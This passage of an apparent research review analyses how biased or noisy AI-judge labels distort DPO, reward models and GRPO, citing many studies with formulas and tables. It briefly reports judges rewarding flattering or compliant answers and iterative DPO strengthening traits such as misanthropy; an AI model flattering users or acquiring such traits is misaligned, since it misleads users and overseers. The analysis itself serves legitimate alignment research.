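Norman and colleagues were more optimistic. Across 21 judges, they found correlations below 0.011 between length difference and verdict, and they suggest that length bias has fallen sharply since 2023. But they used only one judging prompt, and their measure does not subtract human preferences. If people prefer the longer answer to these questions, an accurate judge should show a positive correlation, and a correlation near zero could mean that the judge undervalues longer answers.

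Experiments that add padding come closer to isolating length. Zheng's team took 23 answers containing lists and added reworded copies of the list items. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, a fixed string of harmless padding gave a bias score of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

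Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five of their language-model judges from 2026 penalized it, often rejecting better answers that contained it. Some readers would also count padding as a fault, so not every changed verdict is clearly wrong. These results are compatible with those from *PRIMEAPE*, since a judge can penalize empty repetition and still overrate long, detailed answers.

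### Formatting and style

Layout alone can affect a judge's score. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed only the spacing and indentation of responses and checked whether four judges still gave the same scores. On two of the three benchmarks with this test, the judges were less reliable under layout changes than under paraphrasing. The samples were small, at about ten items per test, and the judges scored single responses instead of comparing pairs.

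The effect of layout on a judge's scores is close to random error if, for example, extra blank lines raise some scores and lower others. It becomes a systematic bias when the judge consistently favors one format, such as bulleted lists.

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, studied judges of mathematics answers and could predict 70 to 75% of their verdicts from simple patterns of language, such as sequences of parts of speech. This does not prove that style caused the verdicts, because stronger models may write differently and also give more correct answers. Better evidence comes from cases in which the weaker of two models was right and the stronger one was wrong. In these cases the judges often picked the correct answer less than 20% of the time, which suggests that the way a capable model writes influenced them.

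A preference for a judge's own style is harder to establish. In *PRIMEAPE*, nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed an excess preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety, which depends less on taste. But GPT-4o-mini, which favored its own responses, rated those of the older GPT-4 lower than the comparison judges did, so a judge does not always favor models from its own family.

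This bias matters most when the two responses in a pair come from different models, as could happen in the training runs by Tsai's team, where GPT-4o also scored its own responses. If both responses come from the policy, the judge can't favor one because of which model wrote it, but it may still favor one that happens to be closer to a style it prefers.

### Agreement with the user

A judge may also favor responses that agree with an opinion the user has expressed. When the user is wrong, an agreeable response is worse than an honest one, and the judge may detect the difference. But the two may be nearly tied on a matter of taste, so even a weak bias toward agreement can decide the label.

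Lukassen and colleagues tested for a related bias, the bandwagon effect, by adding a note saying that 60 to 90% of people believed the worse response was better. The note biased five of the eight typed decision models but none of the 2026 language-model judges, counting a judge as biased if at least five verdicts in 100 changed beyond chance. The language-model result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a judge unaffected by a note about other people's votes could still reward a response for flattering the user. Comparing the judge with human labelers may not reveal that bias either, since the labelers may share it.

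### How much stronger judges help

The best judges of 2026 are much more accurate than those of 2024 when one answer is right and the other is wrong. On JudgeBench, which consists of such pairs, Norman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67% for GPT-4o and 96% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Many pairs that were near-ties for a strong judge in 2024 are therefore easy for a strong judge now.

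On MT-Bench, the same three models each agreed with human preferences on 83 to 85% of the pairs. There may be little room to improve, since Zheng's team found that human experts agreed with one another on only 81% of such pairs.

Position bias has also become smaller. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026 and found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 21 and 37 for two older judges. But many models still change more verdicts when the pairs are difficult. Across 16 judges, Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions and changed fewer verdicts on the harder set.

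Lukassen and colleagues report that judges' sensitivity to emotional tone and fake citations has not weakened since 2024. Strong judges also tend to choose a winner when people see a tie. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges all gave the same wrong verdict in 8.9% of cases, and in 57% of these they preferred one response where the human labeler had chosen a tie.

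## What unreliable labels do to direct preference optimization

When a judge picks a winner between two equally good responses, the label has the same form as one on a pair with a clear winner, and DPO trains on both in the same way. Whether the errors do lasting harm depends largely on whether they cancel out.

### How hard one pair pushes

The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where m is the implicit margin. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives its gradient using the chain rule. The loss's derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). Because the reference model is frozen, m changes only through the policy's log-probabilities, so the gradient of m is β(g_w − g_l), where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. Multiplying the two gives the gradient shown earlier, −βσ(−m)(g_w − g_l). The pair's weight, σ(−m), is 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.12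 at 2 and 0.88 at −2.

The formula includes neither the true quality gap nor the judge margin, so at the same implicit margin, a near-tie with a coin-toss label gets the same weight as a clear win. Iterative training also resets the weights. Tsai and colleagues point out that in their runs the reference model was the starting checkpoint of each round, so all pairs had equal weight at the start of every round, whatever the gap between a pair's scores.

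The weight is meant to concentrate training on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without it. When some labels are wrong, the weight can instead concentrate training on the mislabeled pairs. Suppose the policy has learned to prefer correct answers, with an implicit margin of 2. A correctly labeled pair then has a weight of 0.12. If the judge labels a similar pair the wrong way round, that pair's margin is −2 and its weight is 0.88, about seven times as large.

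### The ideal implicit margin

Suppose a judge compares responses A and B many times and picks A with probability p. Let m be the implicit margin of A over B. The labels for A push the margin up with an average force of pσ(−m), and the labels for B push it down with (1 − p)σ(m). Training settles where the two are equal. Because σ(m)/σ(−m) equals e^m, this happens at

$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ideal margin is 0.20 at p = 0.55, about 2 at p = 0.88, and 4.6 at p = 0.99. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Chen and colleagues' printed formula has an extra factor of β that does not follow from their own equation for the ideal policy.

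If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, m* equals the true quality gap. With enough votes, the judge's chance errors then do no damage, because the proportion of votes for each response determines the size of the gap. Other errors change the target. The table shows the ideal margin of the better response for an unbiased judge, for the same judge with a fifth of its labels flipped at random, and for a judge with a bias of 1 in log-odds toward some feature.

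| Labels | Ideal margin at a quality gap of 2 | Ideal margin at a quality gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Unbiased judge, 20% of labels flipped | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Biased judge, better response has the feature | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| Biased judge, worse response has the feature | 1.0 | −0.80 |

Random flips shrink the target margin but don't change its sign if they affect fewer than half of the labels. The judge's bias reverses the sign on the near-tie, so the policy would learn to favor the worse response even with unlimited data from this judge.

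Direct preference optimization cannot fit some preferences exactly. Its implicit margins between responses must add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. Wills and colleagues show that when a judge's preferences break this rule, for example by favoring A over B, B over C, and C over A, a larger model does not remove the resulting error.

### Why a single label has no finite target

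Most training sets contain only one label per pair, so the observed share of wins is 1 and the margin that minimizes the loss is infinite. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. For a near-tie with p = 0.55, a margin of 0.20 minimizes the expected loss, but the loss on a single label is minimized at plus infinity 55% of the time and at minus infinity 45% of the time.

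On the first pass through the data, the policy can lower the loss on new pairs only by learning something that earlier pairs had in common. On later passes, it can also memorize individual labels, including arbitrary ones. Raising β changes only how far the policy must move to reach a given margin, so the margin still has no finite target. Training stops at a finite margin because the learning rate is small, the run ends, or updates from other pairs reduce the margin. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted, whereas a loss with a finite target could avoid overfitting.

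Hard labels can also make the policy overconfident about pairs it has never seen. Chen and colleagues trained a translation model with DPO on clear pairs only, then measured its implicit margins on new, nearly tied translations. At β = 0.1, the margins averaged 0.7, close to the ideal of zero, but their standard deviation was 13.2, so the policy gave most of these ties a preference probability near 0 or 1. When the team included ties in the training data, the margins on those ties stayed near zero throughout the epoch, which suggests that one pass was not enough to memorize them.

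The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, so a large margin doesn't show where probability has moved. Wills and colleagues note that both responses can become less likely while the ratio moves as intended. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a policy can minimize the DPO loss and still assign almost any probabilities to responses outside the training data. Memorizing a random label can therefore move probability to responses that no judge has compared.

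A wrong label rarely reverses which of two responses the policy is more likely to write. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO seldom changes this order, even when the label is right. If one response is a million times more likely than the other under the reference model, a margin of 0.2 at β = 0.1 changes that ratio only by a factor of about seven.

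### When opposite errors cancel

Two opposite labels on the same pair cancel exactly when the margin is zero, because each has a weight of one half. At any other margin, the label that contradicts the policy has more weight, so the two labels' combined update moves the margin back toward zero.

When each pair has one label, noisy labels can cancel out only across pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that one gradient step makes a response more likely if it won a larger share of its comparisons than the policy's implicit margins predict, and less likely if it won a smaller share. At the start of a round the predicted share is one half, so a response that won two of its four comparisons keeps the same probability. A response that appears in only one pair has won either all or none of its comparisons, so its probability always changes, even if the judge guessed.

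The rule treats responses separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. In an experiment with a single pair, Kim and colleagues found that training also raised the probability of a response similar to the chosen one. With a full dataset, these side effects made many chosen responses less likely. Because the parameters are shared, errors can also cancel across prompts. If one arbitrary label favors a long answer and another favors a short one, their effects on length offset each other, although each label may still have some effect on responses to its own prompt.

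This works only if the errors have no common direction. Suppose 1,000 near-ties have a quality gap of 0.2, and in each pair only one response has a certain feature. The response with the feature is the better one in half the pairs. An unbiased judge favors the feature in about half of them, and chance typically leaves a surplus of about 32 labels for or against it. The biased judge in the table favors the feature in 73% of the pairs, a surplus of about 460 labels. It picks the better response in only 54%, a surplus of about 80. If every pair has the same influence on the policy, this judge moves it toward the feature almost six times as strongly as toward quality. With a hundred times as many pairs, the surplus from bias would grow a hundredfold, while the typical surplus from chance would grow only tenfold.

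*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes the effect of near-ties as a lower signal-to-noise ratio in the gradient. This describes random error well, which more data can average out. Bias in the labels does not average out, because the unwanted part of the gradient is as consistent as the useful part.

Selecting the best of many samples can also make label errors push the policy in the same direction. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyzes this for mathematics problems where an imperfect program checks the answers. Suppose the program accepts 2% of wrong solutions and the policy cannot solve the problem. The chance that at least one wrong solution passes is 8% with four samples and 48% with 32. That solution becomes the chosen response, so every such error rewards the kind of wrong solution that the program accepts.

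### How much random error costs

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how much random label errors hurt performance on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing helpful dialogues. Their policy was T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters and is small by current standards. For each task, they trained the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL as a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as true quality.

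The fine-tuned policy generated eight responses per prompt, which the team randomly split into four pairs. They labeled the pairs with the gold model and corrupted the labels in the three ways described earlier. For each method, they adjusted the noise to produce error rates from 5% to 50%, then trained with DPO at β = 0.5. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained policy's response above the starting policy's.

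Additional noise did more harm when more of the labels were already wrong. When fewer than 30% were wrong, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Later papers often quote only the second figure, which is the one in the abstract, making moderate noise look more harmful than it was. Training still produced a win rate above 50% at 45% noise, but at 50% noise, where the labels contained no information, the win rate fell below 50%, so training had made the policy worse.

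The surplus of right labels over wrong ones helps explain the curve. If a share ε of labels is wrong, this surplus is 1 − 2ε of the total. Raising ε from 10% to 20% reduces the surplus by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while raising ε from 40% to 50% reduces it from 0.2 to zero.

The three kinds of noise did similar harm at equal rates, even though most of the errors in two of them fell on near-ties, where choosing the slightly worse response loses little quality. A loss that weights near-ties and clear pairs alike could explain this result, but the team did not test that explanation.

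The experiment also suggests what happens when quality gaps shrink. With the Bradley-Terry method, the labeler picked the better response with probability σ(gap/τ), so a higher temperature τ meant more errors. On the summarization task, τ = 0.9 gave 20% wrong labels and τ = 8 gave 45%. Dividing every gap by nine is equivalent to multiplying τ by nine. If the gaps shrank ninefold, as they did in the self-rewarding experiment by Wang's team, a labeler with 20% errors would reach about 45%, on the steep part of the curve. This is only an illustration, because the ninefold figure came from another judge's scores on pairs the policy had selected as its best and worst.

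Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, provide a theory of when random errors average out. They measure how often the implicit margin has the wrong sign on new examples after a limited number of training steps. In their model, the examples fall into two groups with opposite preferences, and the policy's internal representations of each group cluster around a different direction. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new examples stays near zero even when a large minority of the labels is wrong. The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as

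$$\frac{1}{c^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where c measures how tight the clusters are. Compared with clean labels, this expression is about 6 times as large at 30% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Halving c makes it four times as large again.

They tested the theory by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements associated with particular traits, using DPO and two related losses. The two groups' average representations were 18.3 units apart in a dataset about willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 units apart in one about the desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy began to fall at a lower noise rate on the second dataset.

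Im and Li point out that a model can separate a pair poorly even when one response is obviously better, so poor separation doesn't imply a small quality gap. Their theory also covers only a fixed dataset with random errors. It gives a reason to expect that more data can compensate for a judge's frequent random errors, but it doesn't show the same for a judge's bias.

### Training with a weak judge

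*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used a weak model's actual mistakes instead of artificially flipped labels. A small model wrote example answers, and a larger one learned from them by supervised fine-tuning. The larger model then went through several rounds of DPO, in which a classifier built from the small model chose the better response in each pair. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. In one setting, a model with 2 billion parameters supervised one with 70 billion.

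Supervised fine-tuning made the larger model better than its supervisor. DPO then added little or nothing, and in some cases made the model worse. To find out whether the labels were responsible, the team repeated the mathematics experiment with a judge that checked responses against the correct answers. This time DPO improved the same starting model, so the model's errors were correctable and the weak labels had kept DPO from correcting them.

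The effect of the KL penalty's strength, β, also depended on label quality. A smaller β, which lets the policy move further, gave better results when the labels were accurate. With the weak judge's labels, a small β damaged the policy, and only a narrow range of larger values brought any gain. Larger values limited the damage but also prevented the big changes the model needed to unlearn the errors in its example answers.

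Gao and colleagues found that a larger β did not help against their artificial noise and sometimes hurt. The type of error could explain the difference. When errors are random, the average direction of training is still right, so keeping the policy close to the reference model mainly slows its progress. But when a judge repeats the same mistake, a policy that moves further from the reference model also learns more of that mistake. Ye and colleagues argue that their weak judge's errors were systematic and came from failures of reasoning, but they did not measure how much of the error was random. The two studies also used different models, tasks and numbers of rounds, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

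The weak comparisons still contained useful information. The team's alternative method had the judge compare each example answer with a new one from the model, kept the preferred answer in the dataset, and trained a new model on the revised set with supervised fine-tuning. This improved the model in all four settings where a small model was the supervisor. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) similarly reports that pairs with small judge margins destabilized preference losses but were useful for supervised fine-tuning. Both results suggest that part of the problem is how DPO uses an unreliable label.

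People working quickly were better judges than the small model. Ye and colleagues collected 1,000 comparisons per round from workers who had 30 to 60 seconds for each. When DPO used these labels and a small β, the policy improved at first and then leveled off. The team thinks comparing answers to ordinary instructions may be fairly easy even under time pressure.

### How errors carry over between rounds

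In iterative DPO, the policy from one round usually becomes the reference model for the next. Every implicit margin then returns to zero, but what the policy learned in the earlier round remains in its parameters. Write π₀ for the starting policy, π_t for the policy after round t, and m_t for the margin of response A over B that the policy gained in round t. Each round's reference is the previous round's policy, so the intermediate terms cancel when the rounds are added up:

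$$\log\frac{\pi_T(A)}{\pi_T(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t$$

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes this as a cumulative reward. With a fixed reference model, a judge that picks A 55% of the time pulls the total margin toward 0.20, however long training lasts. If the reference model is updated each round, each round's target is 0.20 above the new starting point, so the total approaches 0.60 after three rounds.

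Random errors that differ from round to round partly cancel in this sum, while a bias that stays the same is added again each time. The KL penalty does not pull the policy back, because it measures distance only from the latest reference model. Keeping the original reference also has a drawback. The same study argues that once the policy has moved far from a fixed reference, margins on later pairs can become so large that their gradients almost vanish.

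Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested iterative DPO with flipped labels. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on helpful dialogues. The first round used pairs that people had labeled. For each later round, the policy wrote new responses and a reward model scored them to form new pairs. In every round, the experimenters flipped a fixed share of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared the results with the supervised fine-tuned model's responses, which gave these win rates:

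| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The bottom two rows fit the formula. When half the labels were wrong, they favored neither better nor worse responses overall, and the policy lost only 1.6 points between the first round and the third. When 70% were wrong, the labels usually favored the worse response, as a judge with reversed preferences would, even though the flips were random. The policy then lost 6.4 points over the same rounds.

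Flip rates of 10% and 30% are closer to a realistic judge's error rate. The third round undid part of the second round's gain at 10% and nearly all of it at 30%, while the run without flips kept improving. The gap between that run and the 30% run grew from 5.2 points to 10.7. Accumulated errors could explain this, but labels were flipped in every round, so we cannot separate new damage from damage carried over from earlier rounds. Flipping only the first round's labels would be a better test.

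Fu and Xue also replaced the reference model with a weighted average of all the policies so far. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the win rate after three rounds from 59.7% to 68.4%. But it also raised the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% with no labels flipped, so much of the benefit may be unrelated to label errors.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the policy's parameters carry a consistent preference forward. The experimenters ran repeated cycles of DPO on a 4-billion-parameter model that had started to show a trait such as misanthropy. The trait could grow stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The study concerned personality traits, not judging errors, but a judge's steady preference for long or flattering answers could build up in the same way.

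## What unreliable labels do to reward models and reinforcement learning

DPO trains the policy directly on each label. The older method, reinforcement learning, first fits a reward model to all the labels, then trains the policy only on that model's scores. Random label errors may therefore cancel out before they reach the policy, but any error that remains in the reward model affects every response it scores afterwards.

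### How random flips change the fitted rewards

Suppose response A deserves to beat response B in a share p of comparisons, and careless labeling then flips a share ε of all labels, whatever the pair. The share of labels that favor A becomes

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a 90% preference appears in the data as 74%, and a 55% preference as 53%. The reward gap in a Bradley-Terry fit is log(q/(1 − q)), the same as DPO's ideal margin, where q is the preference rate in the data. The flips therefore shrink the gap from 2.20 to 1.05 for the clear pair and from 0.20 to 0.12 for the near-tie. As with DPO, the reward model still ranks both pairs correctly with enough data if the flip rate ε is below one half.

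Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps the most. If 20% of labels are flipped, no response can appear to be preferred more than 80% of the time, so the reward gap inferred from the labels never exceeds 1.39, however bad the losing response is.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to order responses correctly when it is used to pick the best of several. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. Halving every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β, the weight on the KL penalty, so the policy stays closer to the reference model. A smaller β could compensate if every gap shrank by the same factor, but random label flips shrink large gaps more than small ones.

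### Why the right order can still be lost

The first difficulty is that unreliable labels increase the amount of data needed. Distinguishing a 55% preference from a coin toss by two standard errors takes about 400 labels. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, it takes about 1,100. If the flips were concentrated on near-ties and affected 45% of their labels, the same preference would appear as 50.5% and take about 40,000 labels to detect. When each pair has only one label, this evidence has to come from other pairs with similar features.

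Even with unlimited data, a reward model may rank responses wrongly if some are harder to judge than others. Suppose the true reward of response A is 1.5 higher than B's, and that of C is 1 higher than B's, so A is the best. A is long and technical, so 30% of the labels comparing it with B are flipped, compared with 10% of those comparing C with B. The fitted gaps over B are then 0.52 for A and 0.78 for C. If nobody has compared A and C directly, the reward model ranks C first, even though fewer than half the labels on each pair were flipped.

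This reversal cannot happen if the flip rate depends only on the quality gap and falls as the gap grows, because a larger lead over B then always produces a larger share of wins. Frequent random errors on near-ties therefore only make the order harder to find, while errors linked to some other feature of the responses can change it.

A large reward model can also memorize its labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that ordinary training makes this inevitable. They show that if a label is wrong with probability ρ, the expected loss is a weighted average:

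$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{true label}} + \rho\,L_{\text{wrong label}}$$

Training has to reduce both terms, but this leads to memorization only if the dataset is finite and the model is flexible enough to fit individual labels. If ρ is 0.2, the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives the true label a probability of 80%, which is cautious and correct.

A reward model can be very confident in a wrong ranking, whatever caused the error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences. It misranked 433 pairs on RewardBench, a test where the better response in each pair is known. In these pairs, it scored the worse response higher by 3.8 on average and by as much as 20. A gap of 3.8 corresponds to a 98% predicted probability that the worse response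 is better.

The team's own method also learns from how strongly annotators preferred a response. It made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.5. The fall in margins is harder to interpret than the fall in errors, because the method includes a penalty that limits the scale of its rewards.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

Afsharrad and colleagues then corrupted the training labels for their method. These labels have seven levels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). In one version, they replaced some labels with a random level. In the other, they moved labels one level up or down with equal probability. The table shows the average accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a second test of the same kind.

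| Labels corrupted | Random level, RewardBench | Random level, RM-Bench | One-level shift, RewardBench | One-level shift, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 80.8% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 84.6% | 64.7% |

The percentages in the first column overstate how many labels were wrong. A random level reverses the winner only three times in seven, so replacing half the labels with random levels reverses about 21% of those that were not ties. That error rate lowered scores by 8.6 points on RewardBench and 2.5 on RM-Bench. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, since the scores with shifted labels rise and fall by several points without a clear trend.

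Replacing 75% of labels with random ones lowered accuracy by 18 points on RewardBench's hard chat pairs and by 7 points on its ordinary ones. We would expect this if random errors hide small quality differences first, but RewardBench doesn't measure the quality gap between the responses in each pair.

The one-level shifts go in both directions equally often and never change which response wins, since a label of +1 becomes either 0 or +2. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates errors about the strength of a preference. The team calls these shifts "systematic" and concludes that the method absorbs systematic biases, but the experiment does not test a consistent bias toward long or flattering answers.

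Pan and colleagues first estimated the label noise in existing datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP.

These figures include more than careless labeling. The first three datasets contain ratings of individual responses, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses won. Pan's team trains on single responses, but a poor response can win a comparison if the other is worse. A classifier that looks at responses one at a time would therefore disagree with many correct winning labels, and near-ties would add more such cases.

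In their main experiment, the team reduced the ratings in the three cleaner datasets to "good" or "bad" and flipped 20% of the training labels. They then trained a small network to predict the labels from an existing reward model's internal representations. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the predictions for similar responses and drops the labels that fit worst, up to the estimated noise rate. The table shows R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that the predictions explain.

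| Dataset | Ordinary training, 20% flipped | SelectiveRM, 20% flipped | SelectiveRM, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Fifteen existing methods for noisy labels also beat ordinary training on all three datasets, so ordinary training had not used all the useful information in the labels. When the flip rate rose from 5% to 20%, performance fell most on HelpSteer, by far the smallest dataset, which fits the point about finite data. The comparison does not include ordinary training on unflipped labels, so it does not show how much of the poor result on HelpSteer comes from the flips.

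The team then used the reward models to train two 7-billion-parameter policies for 20 steps of reinforcement learning, and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge how safely the policies answered harmful requests. Replacing the ordinary reward model with SelectiveRM raised the share of safe answers modestly, by 1 to 5 percentage points across three tests.

SelectiveRM relies on wrong labels standing out from the labels of similar responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when the errors look like a genuine pattern, as they would if a judge consistently preferred longer answers.

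### Firm scores where people disagree

Labels can also mislead a reward model when nobody has made a mistake. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on the two datasets described earlier, in which several people had judged each pair. When most annotators had called a pair a tie, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes still gave the response it scored higher an average 66 to 67% chance of winning. On pairs with an agreed winner, the average was 75 to 79%.

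Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote lowered the probability on ties to 58% in one dataset and 63% in the other. The Bradley-Terry derivation predicts this averaging, since a majority vote gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous decision.

Using all the votes did not help the model recognize divisive pairs. The team tested whether small reward gaps identified the pairs on which annotators had strong and opposite preferences. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. A reward model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each response scored 0.62 and 0.58 on the two datasets, and it picked the preferred response about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did.

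AI judges were also just as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. In one dataset, the judge named a winner on 73% of the pairs where people agreed and 76% of those where they were strongly divided. It also named a winner on 43% of the pairs that people agreed were ties. When people were divided over whether a model should refuse a request, the judge consistently leaned toward compliance, favoring the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

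A Bradley-Terry score can also hide disagreement because it reflects how often a response wins and ignores by how much. *AnyRank* (2026) illustrates this with robot controllers. A controller that succeeds completely in 70% of trials and fails in the rest wins about 70% of its comparisons against one with a higher average score, 0.85. More data increases the statistical confidence in the wrong order. A response that most readers slightly prefer and a few strongly dislike could gain a high reward in the same way.

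### Close scores in reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a reward model or an AI judge scores new responses as the policy writes them. GRPO, the group-based method introduced earlier, converts the scores for one prompt into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Dividing by s gives prompts the same influence whether their scores span a narrow or a wide range.

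As *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, these advantages do not change if every reward in the group is shifted or rescaled. Four responses with scores of 2, 5, 5 and 8 have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1 give the same advantages, even if the judge would reverse the best and worst responses if it scored them again.

Coarse scores have the same problem. If seven responses score 8 and one scores 7, the lowest-scoring response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.

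When labels on near-ties are close to evenly split, a Bradley-Terry fit correctly gives those responses nearly equal rewards, and the small difference would normally cause a small update. The division in group normalization scales the difference up, so the update is full size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, only the sign of the difference remains. The better-scoring response gets +1 and the other gets −1, so the method treats a near-tie like a clear win, as DPO does at the start of a round.

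### What happens without the normalization

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the effect by splitting each reward into true quality and random noise. If quality varies within a group with variance V and the noise has variance τ², then

$$s^2 \approx V + \tau^2, \qquad \text{share of variance due to noise} = \frac{\tau^2}{V+\tau^2}$$

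Suppose the noise in rewards has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a group of responses with clear differences, where quality has a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for 1% of the variance in rewards. In a near-tied group, where quality has a standard deviation of only 0.1, noise accounts for half. GRPO gives the two groups equal influence because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If it only subtracted the average reward, the near-tied group's advantages would be about seven times smaller than the clear group's.

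Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 user prompts, with a reward model scoring eight responses per prompt. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The change had little effect in mathematics, where a program gave exact rewards of 0 or 1.

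This pattern supports their explanation, but they did not measure the noise in the scores or the results on near-tied groups separately. The gain was also less consistent in a version that rewarded varied responses, where removing the division raised the AlpacaEval result by 3.5 points but lowered the Arena-Hard result by 0.9.

Other results on group normalization are mixed. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation models whose reward is the share of people who named a suggested item. If one response matches the choice of a single person out of 40 and the rest match nobody's, group normalization gives that response the same advantage as if all 40 people had named its item. One such run with a 3-billion-parameter model broke down after about 850 steps. A 2-billion-parameter model trained without trouble once the experimenters controlled response length, and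 it did better with group normalization than with a single scale for the whole batch. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, removing the normalization made no clear difference with two responses per group and helped slightly with four.

Dropping the division shifts influence from near-tied groups to clear ones, so it helps only when some groups are clear. Late in training, most groups may be near-ties, and all the advantages then shrink together. This doesn't make the signal within each group any cleaner, and optimizers that rescale their updates, such as the widely used Adam, may cancel much of the reduction.

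### When errors on near-ties do little harm

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from comparisons alone. The method samples eight attempts at a task, compares them with one another, and uses each attempt's average comparison result as its advantage. Yu proves that flipping each comparison with probability ε multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε. If the flips occur mostly on near-ties, clear comparisons keep almost their full weight.

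The choice of which comparisons to flip made a large difference in LunarLander, a simulation in which a small network learns to land a spacecraft. With correct comparisons, the average final score was 262. Flipping 25% of them at random lowered it to 70, with wide variation between runs. Flipping the same share, but mainly near-ties, gave a score of 258.

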